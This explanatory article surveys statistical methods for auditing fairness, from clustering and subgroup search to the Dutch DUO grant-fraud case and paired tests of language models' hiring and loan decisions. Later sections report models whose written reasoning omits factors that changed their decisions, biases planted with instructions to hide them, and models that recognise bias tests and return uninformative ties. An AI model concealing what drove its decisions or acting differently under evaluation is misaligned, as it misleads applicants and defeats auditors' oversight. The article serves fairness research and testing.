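In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) choose how strict an audit should be based on the consequences of its errors. Wrongly flagging a group means the auditor has to take a second look, while wrongly clearing one leaves it exposed to harm. They applied the more lenient standard to COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 defendants, whom they divided into 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age. The method flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average,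 and allowed a tenth of the flags to be wrong.

The method for clearing groups is stricter and bounds every group's disparity at once. It draws many new samples from the data, records the largest estimation error across all groups in each sample, and uses those errors to set the margins. Estimates for tiny groups vary so much that their errors would usually be the largest, so the method rescales the errors by group size.

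These corrections assume that the auditor chose the groups before looking at the results. If a program picks groups because they fared badly, a test on the same data will exaggerate the gap, no matter how many tests the correction accounts for.

### Clustering step by step

Clustering programs sort rows of data into groups of similar rows. Hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published in 2021 for recommendation systems, directs this sorting towards places where treatment varies. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, added the statistical tests that an audit needs. Their version works as follows:

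1. Choose a measure that gives each person a number, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. To search for errors, use 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.
2. Set aside part of the data, for example a fifth, for testing.
3. Put everybody else in one cluster. In each round, pick the cluster in which the measure has the highest standard deviation, leaving out any that the program has already tried to split.
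4. Split that cluster in two using the inputs. For categories, the program gives each half a centre made up of the most common value of each input, and each person joins the centre that matches on more inputs. For numbers, the centres are averages.
5. Keep the split only if both halves reach a minimum size. Repeat until no more splits are possible.
6. Assign the people in the test data to the nearest centres. Compare each cluster with everyone outside it, and correct for the number of clusters.

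The program uses the measure to choose which cluster to split, but it uses only the inputs to choose where to split it, so it can cut through the middle of a badly treated group. The published procedure also requires at least one half to have an average as high as the original cluster's. This condition is always met, because the original average lies between the averages of the two halves. In practice, the minimum size determines when the splitting stops.

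Holstege and colleagues tested these steps on artificial data with 1,000 people and five clusters, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. When treatment was the same everywhere, the clusters still differed substantially on the data the program had used to form them, but the differences disappeared on the test data. Without the Bonferroni correction, the program raised false alarms in far more than 5% of the simulations, even on the test data.

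Another simulation revealed a problem that neither safeguard solves. The researchers made the true outcome equally common in every cluster and trained a model to predict it. Its predictions still differed between clusters because it calculated them from the same inputs that defined the clusters. One remedy is to shuffle the true outcomes many times and check whether the real differences are larger than those the shuffled data produce.

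### The Dutch student grant

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, it used a scoring rule to help decide whose living arrangements to investigate. The Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) told parliament that the system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

The rule scored students on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents'. Younger students and those living closer to their parents generally got more points. The rule then multiplied the points by 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational level, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. For example, a 21-year-old living three kilometres from their parents got 65 points before the multiplication.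 That became 78 for a student at the lowest vocational level and 52 for one at university, so only the vocational student was rated high risk.

In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, cites the figure in the report DUO commissioned from it. The figure justified an investigation but could not measure the disparity, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest.

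In March 2024, the minister concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, and apologised. In a letter, the minister said that the ministry and DUO had designed the process without proper justification and had not responded well enough to warnings. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), there were still no hard figures on students' origins, and the evidence rested on surnames and estimates.

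The government later set aside €61 million to repay the fines and reclaimed grants. Just over 10,000 students were eligible, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, a Dutch magazine report, so the average is roughly €6,000 each. A new government repeated that it regretted what had happened in Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 2 April. In June 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether and cited DUO as one example, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

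Holstege and colleagues used the case to test whether clustering could have detected the problem without data on origin. Of the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014, they excluded 34,050 whom the rule had not scored, for instance because the distance was unknown, leaving 214,599. Their measure was whether the rule rated a student high risk. The program found three clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
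|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated share with a non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Typical students | All at university, usually living far from their parents | More often in higher professional education | More often in vocational education, living near their parents, and aged 15–18 or 25–50 |

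The share of each cluster rated high risk was almost the same in the test data, which covered 42,920 students, and all three clusters differed significantly from the other students. Data from 2019, when the grant was mostly limited to vocational students, produced two clusters. The rule rated 17% of students in the first cluster and 46% in the second as high risk. An estimated 14% of students in the first and 36% in the second had a non-European migration background.

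### Where the evidence about origin came from

The differences in risk ratings prove very little, because the program built the clusters from education, age and distance, the same variables the rule had used to calculate the scores. The rule multiplied the points of university and vocational students by different factors, so any clustering that separated the two groups would have found different ratings. The tiny p-values confirm only that the rule used its inputs. They would have been just as small if students of every origin had been spread evenly across the clusters.

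The three inputs had four, five and eight possible values, which makes 160 combinations. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European migration background in each combination, and the researchers averaged these shares to get the 10%, 17% and 41%. Without the office's figures, an auditor would have learned only that the rule singled out vocational students who lived near their parents. Someone who knew Dutch society might have suspected a link with migration background, but could not have measured it.

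An auditor who has those figures hardly needs the clustering. Two students in the same cell got the same score whatever their origin, apart from an adjustment based on age records and how long they had lived away from home. The auditor could therefore multiply the number of students from each background in a cell by the cell's high-risk rate, then add up the results for each background. The weighted estimate from the previous section is close to exact in this situation. Even the rounded cluster figures suggest that the rule rated about 28% of students with a non-European migration background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students.

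By the same arithmetic, cluster 3 contained only about 35% of the students with a non-European migration background. Roughly half were in cluster 2, so a remedy limited to the worst cluster would have missed most of the people the government apologised to.

The inputs also differed in how they related to migration background. Vocational education and living close to their parents raised students' scores, and both were more common among students with a non-European migration background. Being young raised the score too, but young students were generally less likely to have that background. The exception was students aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents. Students with a non-European migration background were strongly overrepresented in this group, which an auditor who looked at age alone would have missed.

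Searching the scores also misses what DUO's staff did with them. According to Statistics Netherlands figures reported by Erasmus Magazine, inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when the risk rating was low. Holstege and colleagues could not easily search for wrong ratings instead, because the true outcome was available for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed.

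The case therefore shows that clustering can recover a known problem, but it is weaker evidence that clustering can discover an unknown one. The researchers knew the answer in advance, and four of the seven worked for Algorithm Audit, which publishes the tool. With only three inputs, an auditor could also have read the rule or listed all 160 cells. Clustering is more useful when a model has dozens of inputs and is too complicated to read. Even then, the OECD catalogue entry *Unsupervised bias detection tool* notes that a statistical gap does not establish discrimination on its own, and that experts must judge whether the treatment was unfair.

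### Checking every group that a simple rule can describe

Clustering may never form the group that fares worst. Kearns and colleagues instead define a family of rules, such as every combination of attributes joined by "and", and require the model to treat all the groups they describe similarly. A model passes if, for every group,

share of people in the group × gap from the overall rate ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance the auditor sets. In the Dutch data, the rule rated about 20% of all students high risk, so cluster 3 scores 0.16 × 0.30, or about 0.05. A group containing 1% of students, all of them rated high risk, would score only 0.008. If γ were 0.01, no group smaller than 1% could ever fail. The formula discounts small groups because estimates for them are unreliable, but the harm to each member is no smaller.

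An auditor can treat the search for the worst-treated group as a prediction problem. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants, but only 35% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. Guessing "refused" for members of the group and "approved" for everyone else will be right 56% of the time, which is better than tossing a coin. Conversely, if a simple rule predicts a balanced set of decisions better than chance, either the people who fit the rule or the people who don't are being approved at an unusual rate.

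Kearns and colleagues use this connection to prove that auditing is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats guessing by some margin when one exists, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Computer scientists had already shown that this task is intractable in the worst case, even for "and" rules and for rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Under standard assumptions, no auditing algorithm is guaranteed both to find a violation whenever one exists and to finish in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

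The obstacle in this result is computing time rather than a shortage of data, since the number of records needed to estimate the rates for every "and" group grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. The proof concerns worst-case data, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. But when such a method finds no badly treated group, the auditor still can't rule one out.

Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for groups in the US crime data that Yeom and colleagues later examined for proxies. They defined groups by weighted sums of 18 attributes, mostly about race, which makes it hard to say who is in a group. They then trained models to reduce the worst fairness violation the search could find. Always predicting low crime would have given an error rate of 30%. A model with no detected unfairness had an error rate of about 21%, and allowing a violation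 of 0.025 lowered it to 12%. They measured these results on the training data, so results on new communities could be worse.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) searches only for "and" rules, which are easier to read. It looks for the rule where the share of people who fit differs most between two samples, such as approved and refused applicants. In the loan example from the first section, 67% of approved applicants and 36% of refused applicants lived in postcode A, a discrepancy of about 30 points. The program uses integer optimisation to find the largest discrepancy in the data without listing every rule. The hardness result still applies, so the program can be slow on difficult data.

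They also prove a limit on how much the data can understate the largest discrepancy. With *d* yes-or-no attributes and at least *N* people in each sample,

true discrepancy ≤ observed discrepancy + 4 √[(2*d* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*N*]

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. For ten attributes, 10,000 people in each sample and a probability of 95%, the extra term is 14 points. Reducing it to one point would take almost two million people in each sample. The guarantee covers every rule at once, which is valuable, but at ordinary sample sizes it is too loose to clear a model of moderate disparities. An open toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025), includes the search and can also check a single named group against a tolerance.

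### Multicalibration

Selection rates show how often a group gets a decision, but not whether the scores behind it are accurate. An auditor can check the scores for calibration, as with the imputed probabilities in the previous section. Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and 700 repay. The model looks calibrated overall, but 200 of the applicants work nights, and 180 of those (90%) repay, compared with 65% of the others. The model underrates the night workers, so a lender may refuse them unfairly.

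*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to rule this out. A model is multicalibrated if its predictions are approximately calibrated for every group in a chosen family, including groups that overlap. The family can be very large, but a program must be able to identify each group efficiently from the data. No model could be accurate for a group like "people who will unexpectedly lose their jobs", because nobody can pick them out in advance.

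Auditors usually check a fixed list of groups, so they still have to decide which groups to list. They also have to divide each group by score. With 160 groups and ten score ranges, there are 1,600 cells to check, many with few people in them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that the standard measure can hide large errors in small cells, because it multiplies each error by the cell's share of the data. A 30-percentage-point error in a cell with 1% of the people adds only 0.003 to the measure. The paper therefore also reports each group's calibration error relative to the group's own size, and takes the worst.

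Multicalibration needs true outcomes, which DUO had for very few students. It also assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to biased police records. Large gaps in selection rates can remain, because the method corrects inaccurate scores but not differences that the recorded outcomes support.

### Slice discovery

Engineers have related tools for finding where a model makes the most mistakes. A slice is a set of cases that share a few features, such as "women over 50 working in sales". SliceFinder looks for slices that have a large, statistically significant excess of errors and need as few conditions as possible to describe. SliceLine is faster but requires categories, so the auditor has to divide numbers such as age into bands. A badly placed boundary between bands can hide a group by mixing its members with others.

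Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, avoids these bands with a method from educational testing. The program sorts people by age, for instance, and keeps a running total of how far each person's error is from the average:

W = (1 / σ√*n*) × running total of (error − average error)

Here *n* is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model underrates everyone below a certain age, the total moves steadily away from zero up to that age, then returns towards zero. A peak above 1.36 is significant at the 5% level. The program then splits the data near the peak and repeats the test in each half. One test covers every possible cut-off, so the auditor does not have to correct for trying them all, but the method still corrects for testing several features.

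Suppose the average error differs by 0.2 between two groups of equal size, and σ is 0.5. The expected peak is about √*n* × 0.2 / (4 × 0.5), which is 1.0 for 100 people and 2.2 for 500. In Debelak's simulations, the test detected a difference of this size in 11% of samples of 100 and 94% of samples of 500.

A second test, on the squared errors, shows whether predictions are more erratic for some people. An essay-scoring model might give non-native speakers marks that are consistently too low, or marks that are right on average but often much too high or much too low. Both are unfair, but adding points could fix only the consistent error.

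In samples where no group differed, Debelak's test raised a false alarm 2% to 5% of the time. With its default threshold, SliceLine never flagged anything, even when groups did differ. When no group differed, SliceLine with a more sensitive threshold still flagged something in 94% of samples of 100 people and 26% of samples of 500. The comparison is slightly unfair to SliceLine, which ranks slices by how bad they look and leaves the user to judge statistical significance, but an auditor who treats its top result as a finding would still often be wrong.

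Small groups are still hard to detect. With 500 people and a difference of 0.25, Debelak's test detected the problem 91% of the time when the group had 100 members, but only 32% when it had 50.

Most slicing tools compare a slice with the whole population. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) instead looks for the conditions under which two populations differ most. That could help an auditor who already has a protected group in mind, such as women, but doesn't know which women the model disadvantages.

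### Training for whoever is worst off

Developers can also try to protect unlisted groups without finding them. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) and Lahoti and colleagues (2020) proposed training methods that focus on the parts of the data where the model makes the largest errors, so nobody has to name a group or collect data on membership. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) presents this approach as a way to avoid listing subgroups, and proposes another in which clusters in the data define the groups.

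The approach is a remedy and cannot replace an audit, because it does not reveal who was worst off. Holstege and colleagues note that the resulting models do not always meet the usual standards of equality between groups. The people whose outcomes are predicted worst may be those whose records are wrong, in which case the model would learn from mistakes in the data.

### Choosing the inputs, the minimum size and the measure

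A search limited to the model's own inputs will mostly find groups that the model separates by design. It makes sense to add columns that the model never received, such as the time of the application, the type of device or the office that handled the case. One of these might reveal the midnight applicants from the first section. However, each extra column multiplies the number of possible groups, and written applications contain so many features that they need different methods. The auditor should leave out anything that happened after the decision, such as an appeal, because it would define a group by how the organisation had treated its members.

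The minimum cluster size should depend on the smallest gap that matters. Suppose an organisation refuses 20% of people overall, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a group with a 30% refusal rate. A single test needs about 140 members of the group in the test data. With a Bonferroni correction for 160 tests, each test needs about 330. If the auditor holds back a fifth of the data for testing, the group needs about 1,700 members in the full dataset. The average cell in the Dutch data had about 1,300 students, so merging cells into clusters made gaps easier to detect. But the smallest minimum that Holstege and colleagues considered for the 2014 data was 5,000, which would have prevented a badly treated group of 3,000 from forming its own cluster.

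The report should still list groups below the minimum size. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, flags them as too small to test and reports the smallest difference the data could have detected. Readers can then tell which groups the auditor cleared and which the auditor could not assess.

The search should measure something as close as possible to the actual harm. Home visits, fines and demands for repayment harmed DUO's students, so looking for gaps in visit rates would have been better than looking for gaps in risk ratings. The auditor also has to decide how to rank the results. Multiplying the gap by the group's size puts large groups with modest gaps first, while ranking by the gap alone moves tiny groups up the list and produces more false alarms. Reporting both rankings lets readers see the trade-off.

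### Signs of a spurious group

A group that the search has found may be an accident of the data or of the method. Several signs should make an auditor suspicious:

- The gap shrinks sharply in the test data or in another year's decisions.
- The group's membership changes a lot when the auditor alters the random seed, the minimum size or the boundaries between categories.
- The group is barely above the minimum size, and its description needs several unrelated conditions.
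- The clusters and the scores come from the same inputs, and no outside data connects the group to anything else.

A test can also find a real gap but attribute it to the wrong characteristic. Debelak simulated essays in which 70% of boys chose one topic and 70% of girls chose another, and the model marked down one topic regardless of who wrote about it. The test detected a problem every time, but in about a third of the simulations it failed to identify topic as the cause. An auditor can check the cause by comparing boys' and girls' scores within each topic, then comparing scores between topics within each sex. If scores differ only by topic, the model has no separate penalty for either sex. It may still disadvantage girls overall if they choose the penalised topic more often, which would make topic a proxy for sex.

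## Finding unlisted factors in the decisions of language models

Clustering and slicing need a table with a column for each input. An employer that screens applications with a language model such as GPT or Claude often has no such table. The model reads a CV and a job description, writes some reasoning and then gives a decision. Anything in the text can affect that decision, including details nobody would have put in a column, like a few spelling mistakes or a line about volunteering at a mosque.

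An auditor can still run a paired test, changing one feature of a case and comparing the model's decisions. The difficulty is choosing the feature. Most paired tests have changed applicants' names, because researchers already suspected that names mattered.

### What a CV reveals without a name

Deleting the name from a CV leaves many other clues to the applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that language models could infer applicants' ethnic and cultural backgrounds from CVs for professional jobs in Australia after the researchers had removed identifying details. The remaining details can therefore serve as proxies for background, but as the paper points out, this doesn't show that background affects hiring decisions.

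Writing style can indicate a person's background, as can memberships, languages and volunteer work. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an AI-text detector. It flagged less than 2% of posts overall, but a significantly higher share of those by people who were probably autistic. The researchers found no simple link between the features of those posts and the features people associate with AI writing, so an auditor could not have predicted the result by reading the posts.

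Dialect is the best-studied clue of this kind. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises 2024 research by Hofmann and colleagues on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time. The models described African Americans in fairly positive terms when a prompt named them explicitly, but judged the writer negatively when the prompt contained text in African American English. A test that named the group would therefore have missed these negative judgments.

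Newer models still show this pattern. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models from several regions judged speakers of African American English as potential neighbours and roommates. Nine of the ten associated the dialect with more negative adjectives when judging neighbours, and all ten did when judging roommates. These results are a reason to test dialect in real decisions, but they don't prove discrimination, because the models were choosing adjectives, not deciding whether to refuse someone a flat. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), the effect grows when a model compares two texts directly, as it might when ranking applicants.

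### Conflicting results from name tests

Economists invented the name test to study employers. They sent out applications that were identical except for the name, and White-sounding names got more replies than Black-sounding ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes how researchers later used the same test on language models. One early study found that models gave worse advice about people whose names suggested they were women or from a racial minority, and the worst advice about Black women.

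Other early results are mixed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants when writing hiring emails, and another in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones. The size and sometimes the direction of a gap depended on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. These studies tested only the groups and clues the researchers had thought of.

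### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before deciding. This text can omit a factor that changed the result, so reading it may not reveal everything the model relied on.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. A janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. The model rejected the version in which he was Caucasian, calling the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the version in which he was African American, calling the same figure a "strong income level". Neither explanation gave race as a reason, and someone who read only one of them would have found it plausible.

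Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated pipeline to find factors like this without a list of suspects:

1. **Propose factors.** The program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests features that might sway a biased reader. It never sees the tested model's decisions, so it can't tailor its suggestions to chance patterns in them.
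2. **Drop factors the model cites.** The tested model decides on the original applications. If more than 30% of its responses give a factor as a reason, the pipeline drops that factor. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant also counts as citing it.
3. **Write paired versions.** Another language model rewrites each application twice, once with the factor present and once with it absent or reversed. A checker discards factors whose rewrites change too much else.
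4. **Compare the decisions.** The pipeline starts with about 200 applications. Among the pairs where the decision changed, it again drops the factor if more than 30% of the responses cite it.
5. **Test for significance.** McNemar's test, explained below, shows whether the changes favour one version more than chance would.
6. **Stop or continue.** The pipeline stops testing a factor if the evidence is already strong or if further testing would almost certainly be futile. Otherwise it doubles the sample and repeats the test until it runs out of applications.

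### McNemar's test on 2,500 pairs

Suppose an auditor gives a model 2,500 loan applications, each in one version that mentions a minority religion and one that mentions a majority religion. In 2,145 pairs, the model makes the same decision both times. In 224 pairs, it approves only the minority version, and in 131 it approves only the majority version. The effect is

(224 − 131) / 2,500 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

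McNemar's test ignores the 2,145 pairs that agree, because they contain no evidence about direction. If religion made no difference, the other 355 should split about evenly. The statistic measures how far they are from doing so:

(224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) = 8,649 / 355 ≈ 24.4

For a single test, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 24.4 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. These counts are illustrative, but they closely match a result Arcuschin and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

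Some or all of the 131 pairs that went the other way may be due to chance rather than the model disfavouring minority religions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a decision can change even when the text does not. Random changes are equally likely in both directions, so they make a real effect harder to detect without creating a false one.

Pairing also makes the test much more sensitive. If the model approved about half of all applications, and the auditor compared the two approval rates as though they came from different sets of people, the statistic would be only about 7. That is too low to be significant after the Bonferroni correction, which the pipeline uses because it typically tests 30 to 190 factors per model. With 100 factors, the statistic has to reach about 12.

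Stopping early requires a further adjustment, because an auditor who checks the results repeatedly has several chances to be misled. The pipeline uses the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials, which sets a much higher threshold at the start. After a quarter of the applications, the statistic has to reach about 48 instead of 12. Together, the stopping rules reduced the number of calls to the model by about a third.

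The paper's confidence intervals do not make full use of the pairing. About a third of them include zero, even though all of those effects were significant under McNemar's test. The researchers probably calculated the intervals with a method meant for two independent samples. Their interval for the religion effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired calculation on the illustrative counts gives roughly 2.3 to 5.2.

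### What the pipeline found in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows only the factors that changed decisions without the model citing them.

| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: 1,336 applications | Favoured women in five models | Favoured Black candidates in five models | Spanish ability in one model (4.0 points) |
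| Loans: 2,500 applications | Favoured women in five models | Favoured minority applicants in two models | English proficiency in three models (2.1 to 4.8 points); formal tone in two (3.3 and 4.4 points) |
| Admissions: 1,500 applications | Favoured women in three models | Favoured minority applicants in four models | None |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race effect favoured the minority group. The effects were modest, averaging 3.4 points. In a separate experiment on one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, signalling that a candidate was Black had an effect of 2.0 to 2.3 points, about the same as adding that the candidate was willing to relocate.

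*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found effects in the same direction for gender and race in hiring decisions by 29 models, but the models penalised disabled candidates. Language models therefore do not favour all disadvantaged groups.

The direction of bias can also depend on which decision the auditor looks at. A model could invite more women than men to interview but suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues gave five older models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked for a salary estimate. All five gave estimates 1% to 3% higher for the men. The versions differed in names and pronouns but also in adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up that used the same adjectives in both versions, names and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect.

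The language effects show what a search can add. Nobody had named people who write informally as a group to protect, yet their loan applications fared worse in two models. An auditor can immediately check who writes informally, and whether they belong mostly to one ethnic or age group. Whether a lender may favour formal writing is a separate question.

The pipeline filters out factors that the model cites in its responses, which suits a study of hidden influences better than an audit for discrimination. It found no hidden factors in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, largely because that model openly discusses demographics. For one factor related to race, Grok cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Losing out because of race harms an applicant just as much when the model cites race, so an auditor who uses the pipeline should also test the factors it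 drops.

### How far to trust the results

To test the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. They told the model to favour a group in loan decisions and either to hide this or to state it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and got the direction right every time. It also correctly filtered out all 40 stated biases. It missed the other six hidden ones because the program that checks for cited factors mistook ordinary financial terms for the planted factor.

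This check provides little evidence that the pipeline can detect small effects. The model had instructions to always approve one group and always reject the other, which should change far more decisions than an effect of 3 points. The researchers calculate that, with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the pipeline can reliably detect only effects of at least 4 to 5 points, so it misses many smaller ones. When they ran the loan task five times on one model, the pipeline found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

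Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict corrections suppress borderline results. The corrections do leave real factors off the list, but they probably make the reported effects too large. If a 3-point effect has to measure 4 points to be noticed, its reported size will usually be an overestimate. As with clusters, the solution is to measure each flagged factor again on fresh applications.

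A rewrite can also change more than the factor it is supposed to test. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, but some problems remain in the paper's own examples:

- **Formal tone:** The casual version of a loan application asks for money for a nice vacation. The formal version asks for a "much-needed" one for the applicant and his family. The model may have responded to the family.
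- **Spanish ability:** The rewrite adds fluency in Spanish, but also experience translating documents. The second addition is extra work experience. A follow-up experiment suggested that part of the effect was specific to Spanish rather than to knowing any second language.

It makes sense for an auditor to read a sample of the pairs behind every finding and to retest important factors with hand-edited versions.

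The pipeline can't find a factor that hasn't been suggested. Its suggestions come from one language model reading 30 applications, so they will mostly be things the model already associates with bias. The planted-bias check does not measure this weakness, because the researchers supplied the factors. More suggestions could come from people who know the applicants, or from the searches described in the previous section once somebody has recorded features of the text in columns.

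A model can also cite a proxy in place of the group. Suppose it cites "community leadership" as its reason for preferring a candidate, and her CV shows that she chaired a society for Black engineers. The pipeline would count race as unmentioned, although the explanation refers to something closely tied to it. A human reader could wrongly accept the explanation as unrelated to race. To tell whether leadership or race made the difference, the auditor has to vary them separately, for instance by changing the CV so that she chaired a society for engineers in general.

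### Newer models and noisy decisions

Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models and found no clear demographic effects. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The applications in each comparison differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction.

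The strongest hint was that applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants on a scale from 1 to 5. Arcuschin and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one is tiny. In yes-or-no decisions, the difference was 0.2 percentage points in favor of White applicants, with a margin of error of less than half a point. However, the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and a name can change a yes to a no only if the application was already borderline.

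The study also shows that an audit can fail if it presents near-identical applications together. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually said it was a test of bias. They also ranked the copies equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference, but a test that always produces ties can't reveal one. When the applications varied in quality, the models volunteered that it was a bias test only 2% of the time. Auditors should therefore present one version at a time or mix the versions in with different applications, and vary the order, because being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic effect in the rankings.

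In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two later models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. They first had the models score 572 unchanged CVs seven times and drew up a shortlist of five for each job. In an average run, 30% of Luna's usual shortlist and 18% of Sol's dropped out.

They then added a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin to each CV. Depending on the group, this removed 25% to 50% of Luna's shortlisted candidates and 4% to 15% of Sol's. An auditor who ran Luna once with new names and saw a third of the shortlist drop out might report serious discrimination, but rerunning Luna on the same CVs would have had nearly the same effect. Neither model's scores differed significantly between groups, but Luna's scores vary so much from run to run that a small bias could go unnoticed. The same study detected differences of under half a point out of 100 in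 a more stable system, which returns probabilities without writing any text.

An auditor can deal with this noise by running each version several times or by using more pairs. Suppose the auditor tests 100 factors and wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3 percentage points. That takes about 2,100 pairs if 10% of pairs give different decisions, and about 4,100 if a noisier model raises that share to 20%. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of four open-weight models, made 20 calls for every CV, even with the setting meant to minimise randomness.

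An audit that finds no discrimination also covers only the decisions it tested. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals that influence models' hiring decisions differed between demographic groups even where hiring rates did not. Such a difference harms nobody while it changes no decisions, but it could affect them under a different prompt or a stricter cut-off.

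### How much weight a factor deserves

A paired test can show that a factor changes decisions, but not whether the change is too large. A patient's neighbourhood or occupation, for example, can contain information about health. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compares how much models rely on such information with how much it predicts.

In their main experiment, each prompt uses twelve numbers to describe each of two simulated patients and asks which patient should get priority. Eight of the numbers always help predict a patient's risk. The other four are proxies, which tend to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentions. The researchers control how much these four add to the prediction. The prompt also lists 80 other patients with their risk scores, so the model has a chance to learn how much each number helps predict risk.

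To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao replace one patient's four proxies with the values that the patient would have had in the other group. Everything else stays the same. Reliance is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chooses that patient. They compare it with two standards:

- **The true rule:** This is the formula that generated the risk scores. It shows how much someone with complete information would rely on the proxies.
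- **A statistical learner:** This is a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 patients. It shows how much reliance the evidence in the prompt supports.

The second standard is fairer to the model, because nobody could work out the exact formula from 80 noisy examples.

When the proxies carried no information about risk, the justified reliance on them was zero by both standards, but the four language models still relied on them by 21 to 29 points. Since the proxies were higher in one group, the models favoured that group without any information about who belonged to it.

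The researchers then made the proxies more informative in steps, until the regression's reliance had risen from 0 to 23 points. Pooled across three of the four language models, reliance rose about 5% as much, or roughly one point. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, had a similar rise at first, but in a repeat its reliance rose 28% as much as the regression's.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance was 24 points when it should have been zero, and 21 points when it should have been 23. An audit that used an ordinary paired test would report almost the same effect in both cases, although the first is entirely unjustified and the second is about right.

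This seems to happen partly because models treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. Wu and Xiao tested this by dividing each uninformative proxy into four bands and labelling them either from "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Original numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
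| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Reliance was lower with arbitrary codes in all four models, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. In every model except Qwen, switching from exact numbers to four levels reduced reliance more than removing the order did. An auditor can easily try both changes on fields such as income bands or neighbourhood deprivation scores, which have a clear order and often differ between groups.

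In one condition, the models' reliance on the proxies differed by almost 17 points while their accuracy differed by about 2, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

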